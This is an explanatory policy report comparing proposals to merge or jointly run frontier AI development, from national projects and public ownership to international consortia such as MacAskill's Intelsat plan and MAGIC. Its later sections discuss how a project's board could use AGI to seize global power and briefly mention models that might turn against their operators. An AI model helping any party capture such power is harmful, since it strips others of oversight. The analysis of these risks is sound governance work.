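# Consolidated or Joint Frontier AI Development: Coordination, Capture and Future Options

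## What consolidation means and how concentrated frontier AI is

Consolidation of frontier AI development means any change that leaves fewer independent organisations deciding how to build the most capable AI. These organisations, called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Two of them might merge, a government might combine them into a national project, or several governments might set up a joint laboratory. Supporters of such plans mostly want to end the race between developers and make it possible to slow development. Critics fear that a single developer would have no rival to check it, and that whoever gained control of it might never give it up.

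In October 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told his staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

One option was an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would enforce safety standards on developers, who would continue to build their own models. Another was the "Demis plan", which Altman named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It would merge the leading labs, or pool their output, in an institution like the European particle-physics laboratory CERN, and supply the resulting models to participating countries. Under what Altman called the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one developer would reach recursive self-improvement, where AI does the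 research that produces more capable AI, which then does the research faster. That developer would grow rich and use its wealth to deprive everyone else of computing hardware.

Altman favoured the inspection body. He said of the single dominant firm, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). Long Yue's fuller Chinese account, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (2026), reports that he included that option only for completeness and told staff that OpenAI must decide within a year which route to push. He also conceded that inspection and merger both need large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and that OpenAI cannot give ground to competitors in the meantime. All this comes second-hand from two people who knew what he had said, so the wording may not be exact.

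These preferences go back years. Long Yue recalls that Altman and two OpenAI colleagues called in May 2023 for something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and track computing power. Hassabis suggested his CERN-like institution about a decade ago and still supports it. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him at Davos that January, saying it was always his dream that the labs would collaborate "in a scientific way" as the field neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

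### Who owns the project, and who else may build

Most of the proposals can be classified by who owns the project and whether anyone else may still do frontier development. An exclusive project is the only one allowed to do frontier development in its territory or among its members. A non-exclusive joint lab belongs to several states or bodies and works alongside existing developers without replacing them.

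| Owner | Others may still build | Others may not, or cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Merger of some developers; merge-and-assist clause | One firm that cuts all rivals off from chips |
| One state | Public lab beside private developers | Exclusive national project |
| Several states | Non-exclusive joint lab | Exclusive international project |

A merge-and-assist clause is a developer's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and start helping it. The clause removes only the developer that made the promise from the competition.

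Ownership determines who could abuse the project, and exclusivity determines what alternatives remain if they do. Critics worry about capture, where control passes to a person or group that uses the project for its own ends and can't easily be removed. If a joint lab with five outside competitors were captured, that would be bad, but the competitors could still build something else. Under an exclusive project, they would have no right to do so, and after a few years they might not have the staff or hardware either.

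Altman's inspection body is not in the table because it would leave the number of developers unchanged. It would still centralise some control, since an inspectorate that can forbid a training run has that power over every developer. Some plans combine inspection with consolidation. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described an inspection agency together with a "CERN for AI" that would move frontier training runs into a single facility. Under this plan, only countries that signed up to verifiable rules on safe computing could import chips in large numbers.

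The line between the table's columns is also less sharp than it looks. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage argues for one civilian project that pools the resources of many companies and countries, starting from a small coalition. He says his definition leaves open, among other things, how far the project would consolidate development and how far it would operate alongside existing efforts. In the version he prefers, the size of the project's lead matters more than a ban on rivals. If the lead were large enough, a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety entirely, so the project could take its time. Rivals could still legally build, but in practice this is close to exclusivity, so judging what a proposal would do requires knowing its expected lead as well as its legal terms.

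### One label, many proposals

The phrase "CERN for AI" obscures these differences. The original CERN dates from 1954 and receives public funding from its member states, as Chatham House explains. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly proposed an AI counterpart at a United Nations-backed summit in Geneva in 2017, and people have since used the name for very different designs.

The Simon Institute, a Geneva policy organisation, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label "CERN for AI". Their aims differ. Some would create a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, while others would set up an international safety institute to test models or keep Europe competitive in computing power. Only some would have states jointly build frontier models. GCSP, a security-policy centre also in Geneva, held a debate with the institute's Kevin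 Kohler among the speakers. It started from similar doubts about whether the money should go to frontier training, socially useful applications or basic safety research, and whether the result should be a central facility, a distributed network or just a way of sharing costs.

Individual proposals differ widely in how much they would consolidate development. Marcus's *A CERN for AI* calls for a CERN for AI safety, which could do all its work without training a frontier model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution that would build trustworthy AI and strengthen Europe's technology sector. This would increase the number of developers in the world by one. At the other end, *We can prevent AI disaster*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, backs a single international lab called MAGIC. A global moratorium would stop anyone else from using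 more than a set amount of computing power to create AI, and MAGIC would share its breakthroughs only after proving them safe.

Of these, only MAGIC is consolidation as defined here. The European lab would be the opposite. Support for a CERN for AI is therefore very weak evidence of whether someone thinks rival developers should continue to exist.

European researchers disagree about the label "CERN". In *The European Commission is playing with words*, the research confederation Cairne says that none of the Commission's initiatives is a CERN. CERN rests on an international treaty, takes only public money and does not answer directly to any company or single nation. The Centre for Future Generations' *the RAISE trilemma* warned that RAISE, the flagship European scheme, could end up "everything and nothing at once" for lack of focus.

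### How concentrated the frontier already is

There are between five and about eleven frontier AI developers today, depending on the definition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, names five developers with the most computing power, all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) in principle also counts developers with fewer resources whose models are globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese labs. Including the six leading Chinese AI firms that Epoch AI refers to in *Geopolitics of AI* brings the total to about eleven. Together, those six firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

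Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is a finer measure. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The estimates below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides each median by 16 million, Epoch AI's reference figure for all the AI compute then in operation.

| Developer | Median (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range (millions) | Approximate world share |
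|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

These add up to roughly 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. The total is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how long chips take to go from sale to use. If the lag is two quarters instead of one, the world total falls to about 12 million and the five have half of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their share at "probably" less than half.

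So a merger of all five leading developers would, on the central estimate, still leave most of the world's AI chips outside it. Many of those chips are used to serve cloud customers, recommend videos or run smaller models, and many belong to Google and Meta anyway. But an exclusive project could not ignore them, so merging the labs would not be enough. This is why the Future of Life Institute's plan includes import restrictions and MAGIC includes a moratorium.

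Ownership of AI compute looks more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, some of which are also their competitors. Google is one of Anthropic's main suppliers, and in 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Counting five independent developers therefore makes the market look somewhat more competitive than it is, because Anthropic depends on Google and xAI for hardware.

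Chip supply is concentrated in even fewer companies. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in China, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A project confined to the United States could cover most of the world's compute, while an international project that excluded it could cover very little. But compute is an imperfect guide to capability. The leading Chinese labs stay competitive with much less of it, so an American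 project with nearly three-quarters of the compute would still have foreign rivals.

All these figures are changing quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two companies held 20% of the world's computing power between them and kept growing a third faster than the world as a whole, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive, and chip supply or money could well run short first. But consolidation might happen this way without a treaty, merger or law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called himself "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that came "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep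 discomfort*).

### What waiting is worth

If consolidation is risky and might be permanent, the natural advice is to delay it until more is known. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value. It matters most when a decision leads to lock-in, a situation that is very hard or impossible to reverse.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an exclusive project is worth +10 if it turns out well governed and −10 if someone captures it. The two outcomes are equally likely, nobody can undo the project, and leaving things as they are is worth 0. Starting the project now then has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0.

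Now suppose that a few years' delay would reveal which case holds. Half the time the news is good and the project goes ahead, yielding +10, and otherwise everyone stays out and the result is 0. Waiting is therefore worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The project itself is no better, so the whole gain comes from being able to decline it when the news is bad.

But the race goes on during those years. Let d be the chance that it ends in a disaster worth −10 before the news arrives. Waiting is now worth

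5(1 − d) − 10d = 5 − 15d,

which reaches zero at d = 1/3. Below that, waiting is better. Above it, acting at once is better, even on a coin-toss about capture. Both choices can be irreversible: a captured exclusive project may last indefinitely, and so may the damage from a race that went wrong while everyone was gathering evidence. An appeal to option value that counts only one of these has assumed its conclusion.

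The one-third threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chance of good governance is 80%, acting now is worth 6 and waiting is worth 8 − 18d, so waiting is better only if d is below 1/9. Waiting must also bring useful evidence. If that evidence points the right way only three times in four, the value of waiting when d is 0 falls from 5 to 2.5, and the original threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/5. If waiting brings no evidence, it has no advantage at any d.

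The result changes most when we drop the assumption that nobody can undo the project. If the members could dissolve a captured project early enough to limit the loss to 2, acting now would be worth 4 at even odds. Waiting would then be better only if the chance of disaster were under 1/15, or about 7%.

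## The case for one national project

The best-known case for a national AI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join. He did not think this required literal nationalisation, and suggested that the labs might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

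Aschenbrenner's argument is partly about secrecy. Being ahead is worth little if a foreign intelligence service can copy a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. He doubts that any private company could hold off a determined state, because that would take strict vetting, constant monitoring, sealed workplaces and physical defence of the data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues for deeper government involvement, on the grounds that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

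Aschenbrenner also thinks that no chief executive should command what may become the most powerful weapon in existence. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. The labs' own governance structures, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. This argument works only if the restraints on the military also apply to the AI project. They barely applied to the Manhattan Project, which Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about. This time, he would have the Senate confirm the key officials. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct US government control.

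A lab that wants to slow down depends most on its lead over rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best American lab is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of the best foreign lab. It can pause for two months before someone overtakes it, or for eight if the American labs merge. Aschenbrenner calls this spending "some of our lead". His example is delaying a training run by three months while researchers work out whether ambiguous test results mean that the next model might turn against its operators.

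The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders think Chinese open models may be only a few months behind the leading American labs, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026). If they are right, a merged project could make about one delay of the kind Aschenbrenner describes without losing its lead.

Pooling compute would add less to the lead than one might expect. According to Epoch AI's figures, the five best-equipped American developers together have about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest of them. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, so a full merger would give it about as much as eleven months of growth at that rate. The gain would come only once, and some of the chips are used to serve customers. Merging the staff would also end much duplicated work, though nobody has a comparable estimate of its value.

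### The Commission wanted to go faster

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first of its 32 recommendations. The Commission is an official adviser to Congress, and all 12 members approved the report. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a DX rating, the highest priority in the defence procurement system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

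The Commission's recommendation has little in common with Aschenbrenner's plan on slowing down. The Commission asked for funding for several companies to race. It did not call for merging labs, barring anyone from development or pausing for safety, so its recommendation isn't consolidation in the sense used here. The DX rating could still push towards consolidation, because when chips are short and the programme's orders are filled first, developers outside it have to wait, even though no law forbids them to build.

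Congress has not set up the programme. In its 2025 report the Commission called for another big effort, this time on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

### Public ownership

Other supporters of state control worry less about China than about who owns the labs. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. He also points out that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman thinks people who believe this and keep developing AI anyway should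 not be the ones deciding.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a version of public ownership in a June 2026 bill. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, giving the government a 50% share. A fund would hold and vote the stock under a seven-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Sanders wants the public to be able "to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. The campaign group MoveOn backs the bill in its petition *Tell Congress*, but the bill has little chance in a Republican Congress.

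Donald Trump likes the general idea of a public stake, and Roll Call quoted him in June as saying that "pieces could be given to the American public". He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Altman first pitched the administration a fund of donated shares in early 2025. By July 2026 he was suggesting that each leading company give 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Anthropic was not taking part in the talks.

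A 5% stake brings in money but almost no control. Sanders's 50% stake would give a single board, run by presidential appointees, a large say in every major American lab and the power to block decisions at all of them. This would consolidate the labs under one body, although they would remain separate companies on paper.

But the same board would have a reason not to slow down. The fund could never sell its shares, and it would pay out up to 5% of their average value each year from company dividends. Sanders estimates the fund at nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*), so payments could reach about $350 billion a year, from an industry in which many firms make no profit. A board that halted development would cut the income of the voters it answers to. Critics cited by Tech Times also object that the government would profit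 from companies it is supposed to regulate, and would favour today's largest firms over newcomers. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a pattern in which every big communications technology eventually prompts calls for central management in the name of safety or sharing the wealth.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (no connection to the senator's bill) suggest something narrower. According to InternetUA, they want the US to consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if the two prove financially unviable in the market, because the labs would still be worth having. Nationalising them would also be cheaper at that point.

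### How a government could combine the labs

The easiest route is for the government to offer the labs contracts that provide money, power and chips for a joint programme. Competitors who pool their work would normally risk breaking antitrust law, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a legal defence. The same act underlies the DX rating, so a president could do a fair amount without new legislation.

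Forcing companies into a national project is much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. If half the stock of the largest AI companies is worth $7 trillion, buying all of it would cost about $14 trillion, or roughly two years of federal spending. Buying only the frontier labs would cost less, but Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to companies that use their models throughout their businesses. Those labs would first have to be split off, as Sanders's bill would require.

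Even then, the government would have the model weights and perhaps the staff, who could resign. Cloud companies own most of the hardware, so the government would need contracts or further seizures to get the chips. To make the project exclusive, Congress would have to ban frontier development by anyone else.

For these reasons, outright nationalisation may never happen, and a gradual version looks more likely. In soft nationalisation, the government leaves the labs in private hands and adds controls as its security worries grow. It might begin by requiring incident reports and placing inspectors in the labs, then require approval for large training runs or important customers, and later put its own people on boards or choose executives. At the extreme, it could move the labs' main teams into a federal agency, which would in effect merge them. The table compares a merged project with the lesser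 steps.

| What supporters want | One merged project | Separate labs under growing state control |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute and talent | Yes | Little, unless the state steers chips to one lab |
| Strong security | The state provides it directly | Possible through vetting, inspection and security rules |
| One chain of command | Yes | Partly: officials can veto, but managers still run each lab |
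| Power to pause | One order stops the project | A licensing office can hold back every lab at once |
| Alternatives if officials abuse their control | None, if the project is exclusive | Other labs keep their staff and hardware, though under the same officials |

Only pooling clearly needs a merger, and by the arithmetic above, pooling compute is worth about eleven months. The rest mostly needs authority over the labs, which a government can have without combining them. Aschenbrenner would answer that rules are too slow. He expects a year in which the situation changes every week and officials must make life-or-death decisions on poor evidence, which he thinks is more like fighting a war than setting standards. That is a good argument against a regulator that takes two years to write a standard, but a weaker one against officials who already have inspectors in the labs and the power to stop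 a training run.

### What Washington has done so far

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Genesis is a science programme in which the Department of Energy is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one platform for training scientific models and automating research. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which continued building their own models. Genesis therefore adds a public effort alongside the private ones without consolidating them.

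The Super Intelligence Force sounds more like Aschenbrenner's project. Trump announced it in October 2026 to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Days earlier he had ordered a replacement for the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House (*Fact Sheet*, 2026), so the name reflects official vocabulary and is not evidence of a plan to build superintelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission shares the leadership (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), which is a little suggestive because his agency polices mergers. But Trump gave the Force no stated powers at its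 launch, according to The News International (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and ordered work on incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It has a 120-day deadline and told the labs that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). These tasks belong at the mild end of soft nationalisation because none of them involves merging labs or limiting who may build.

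The government may also ask a developer to remove safeguards. Anthropic would not give the Pentagon its models unless certain safeguards stayed in place, and in February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, according to Tech Times. Anthropic lost a customer but stayed in business. Its managers would have had much less room to refuse inside a national project.

Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast has not yet been proved wrong. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that it is more than a forecast, because telling officials that AI is a matter of national defence and that a state project is inevitable makes a dangerous race more likely.

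### How well the Manhattan Project fits

Aschenbrenner uses the atomic bomb partly to show that governments start late. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Washington's slowness today is therefore only weak evidence that it will never start a national AI project.

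The economics fit much worse. In 1941 nobody was selling nuclear energy, so the army had no customers to cut off, industry to displace or shareholders to buy out, and contractors such as DuPont had other businesses to go back to. AI labs already sell their models to the public. A government that took them over would have to withdraw those products or run a consumer business inside a secret defence project, where every release would give outsiders something to study. It would also have to replace the private money that now funds frontier development, whereas in the 1940s there was hardly any to replace. Aschenbrenner expects private civilian uses to flourish once the danger has passed, as the Boeing 707 followed the company's bombers, but in AI the civilian products came first.

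*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* goes further and compares AI to electricity. Every tank and missile depends on electricity, yet the government never nationalised its invention, and the government remains an ordinary customer for electricity, steel, computing and the internet. Aschenbrenner answers that private companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never own a finished one. The disagreement is about whether a finished frontier model is more like a warhead or a power station. Neither comparison settles much, because people currently use the same model to write software and to look for ways into other people's computers.

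### Whether it would be run well

A merged project might be badly managed. AI progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, code and which experiments to drop, and two teams with identical chips can move at very different speeds. With several companies, the best-run one sets the pace, whereas a single project's pace depends on whatever management it happens to get. If we score management from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely, a single project averages 0.5, while the best of five independent labs averages 5/6, or about 0.83. Government procedure would probably widen the gap.

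That comparison is a bit unfair to the merger. A merged project could put the best lab's managers in charge and give them 3.5 times the chips, and an arrangement like Boeing's would leave them to run the work. Some supporters would also welcome a slower project because they want AI development to slow down. But a project slowed by its own bureaucracy uses up its lead without doing the safety work that the lead was meant to allow.

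Aschenbrenner concedes that he is "not confident that a government project would be competent", and bases his case on the claim that startups would be worse. He also wants the government to start a couple of years early, to allow time to tighten security, brief officials and build a working merged lab. If the lead over foreign rivals is only a few months, a project that began during a crisis could lose all of it while reorganising.

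## The case for one international developer

A merged American project would stop the American labs from racing each other, but every other government would have to trust Washington or build its own AI. Some people therefore want several states to own a single developer together. The members would have little reason to race because they would all own the same models, and they could agree to slow down without losing ground to each other. Ideally, no president or prime minister could direct the project alone.

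The philosopher William MacAskill gives an unusually detailed plan, including a draft treaty, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. He supports it only tentatively and is sure many of the specifics are wrong.

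### MacAskill's two aims

MacAskill thinks most of the benefit of an international project would come from giving it a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, for at least a short time, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

A monopoly would let the project pause at dangerous moments, which MacAskill thinks could be hugely valuable even for a few months at a time. The project could also ban the most dangerous uses of AI and guard the model weights more easily. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get well ahead of everyone else.

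This would bring AGI sooner, even though the plan is meant to buy time. MacAskill argues that AI systems will eventually do much of the safety research themselves, so a month of delay at that point would be more useful than a month now. The plan backfires if the governments build up a lead and then don't use it to slow down.

He expects a coalition to resist dictatorship better than a single democracy would, because each member will fear the others and insist on safeguards. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group of them is less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

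### Who joins, and on what terms

The plan has nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of advanced chips. MacAskill would like a group of the smaller democracies to form a bloc before bargaining with the United States, because they would get better terms. Taiwan matters more to chipmaking than any of these countries, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make China more willing to join.

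Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing, unless the project approved them. The project would also have to check that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI, so Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind could continue as contractors.

Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members. They would get a small share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to models, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. MacAskill would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade.

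### What the US could do with 52%

Only countries could vote, and their votes would be in line with their equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

A simple majority would settle most questions. For major decisions, MacAskill's main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes.

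| Rule | Can the US pass a decision alone? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes, with 52% | Nobody |
| Two-thirds of votes, once countries have bought all of the last 23% | No, it is 14.7 points short | Countries with just over a third of the votes |
| Two-thirds of votes, before anyone has bought the last 23% | Yes, with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5% | Nobody |
| Two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | No, it needs five other founders | Any four other founders |

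The third row is a problem for the draft treaty. Companies' shares carry no votes, so the US would lose its two-thirds majority only when other countries had bought more than one percentage point of the last 23%. If companies bought nearly all of it, the US would keep that majority indefinitely. The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. In that case the US would start with 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 points to end its two-thirds majority.

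Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so under the draft wording the US might be able to rewrite the whole agreement alone in the early years. The six-founder rule in the main proposal would prevent this, so that rule provides nearly all the protection against the US.

The other major decisions include which lab gets the contract, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and which principles the AI must follow. MacAskill's example is that the AI should not be loyal to any one country or person. The list does not include pausing a training run or moving the 10²⁷ limit, so Washington could presumably decide both alone, within a safety policy that must be approved by two-thirds of the votes.

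MacAskill intends other countries to have a say over only a few decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as the core idea, because it keeps the project quick and makes it easier for the US to accept. But one of the main attractions of a joint project is the ability to slow down, and under this design the decision to do so would rest mostly with one government.

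As long as the US holds more than half the votes, no decision can pass without its support under any of these rules. The US could therefore veto any attempt to enforce the treaty against itself.

### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards. Half the project's data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use the weights unless six founders agreed.

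He suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing or something similar. In a six-of-nine version, engineers choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the secret key, and give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders working together would learn nothing about it.

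This scheme is weak because a model has to be decrypted before it can run. Unless the hardware prevents it, whoever controls a data centre while the model is running may be able to take a usable copy. American soldiers could also reach a kill switch on American soil before anyone in Wellington pressed it. MacAskill thinks the US might refuse kill switches anyway. His fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own. The American share would remain intact if the other founders destroyed theirs. The draft treaty mentions neither kill switches nor divided weights.

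Suppose, for illustration, that each founder has a 10% chance of coming under an authoritarian leader during the project, independently of the others. A purely American project then has a 10% chance of coming under such a leader's control. Under the six-founder rule, an American autocrat would need at least five of the other eight founders to have authoritarian leaders too, and the chance of both happening is about one in 23,000. But if the autocrat could seize the data centres and weights, with a 50% chance of success, the risk would rise to about 5%, almost regardless of the voting rule.

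### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggested a much stricter arrangement, which would prohibit anyone outside the consortium from conducting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Cloud companies would have to refuse larger jobs, and members would restrict chip exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

They go this far because a model might become dangerous while it is still training, so inspecting the finished product could come too late. MAGIC would first try to match existing models with designs it could prove safe, and only then slowly build more capable ones, stopping whenever the proof failed. *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a global cap on compute so that its researchers could work without racing anyone. Unlike MacAskill's proposal, which would start by speeding up, MAGIC would slow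 everything down at once.

MAGIC would also admit more countries. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the US and China could champion it together, from a neutral site such as Singapore. They concede that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. They would let many countries join the ban but give few people access to the most sensitive research. They also expect that the compute limit will need to fall over time, as better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

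They give no voting rule, though, and set political feasibility aside. MAGIC is the more direct answer to racing, but it does very little to address concerns about who would control the world's only lawful AGI project.

### Hassabis's CERN

Demis Hassabis's proposal is looser than either. At Davos in January 2026, he imagined an international body where the best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with help from philosophers, social scientists and economists, according to New Savanna. He didn't say who would vote, or whether anyone else could keep building AI. A year earlier, he had no specific plan for international cooperation, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

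Hassabis seems to have a temporary arrangement in mind. In 2024 he described countries cooperating to build AGI on safe designs, after which different people and countries could have their own systems. When *Time* asked what kept him up at night, he named cooperation between countries, companies and researchers in the final steps toward AGI (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

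By July 2026 Hassabis was campaigning instead for an American standards body, which he proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would test the most capable models for up to 30 days before release and could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs, but those labs would remain separate. He hoped to have it running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In August he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

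Hassabis does not withdraw the CERN idea in the July essay. But he offers less support for an exclusive project than the phrase "Demis plan" suggests, because he has not clearly asked for exclusivity and his most concrete proposal does not involve a merger.

### If the first project became a world government

MacAskill's care over votes makes more sense given the argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that the first AGI project could end up ruling the world without anyone planning it.

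The argument assumes that engineers can make AGI follow whatever principles they are given. Someone then has to choose the principles, and the obvious candidate is the project's board. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then decide what happened to everyone, including whether to hand power back to national governments.

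How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs outside suppliers. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government can watch it and take it over. A single government would have no such overseer, but foreign rivals could threaten it with war or cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the suppliers of that equipment would have less to fear. Adding countries therefore makes it harder for one leader to take over the project, but also harder for the rest of the world to resist it.

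Forethought still prefers several governments to one, because the others can push back if one turns authoritarian. It also prefers a club of democracies to a global body. One reason is a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join a project, 31% did.

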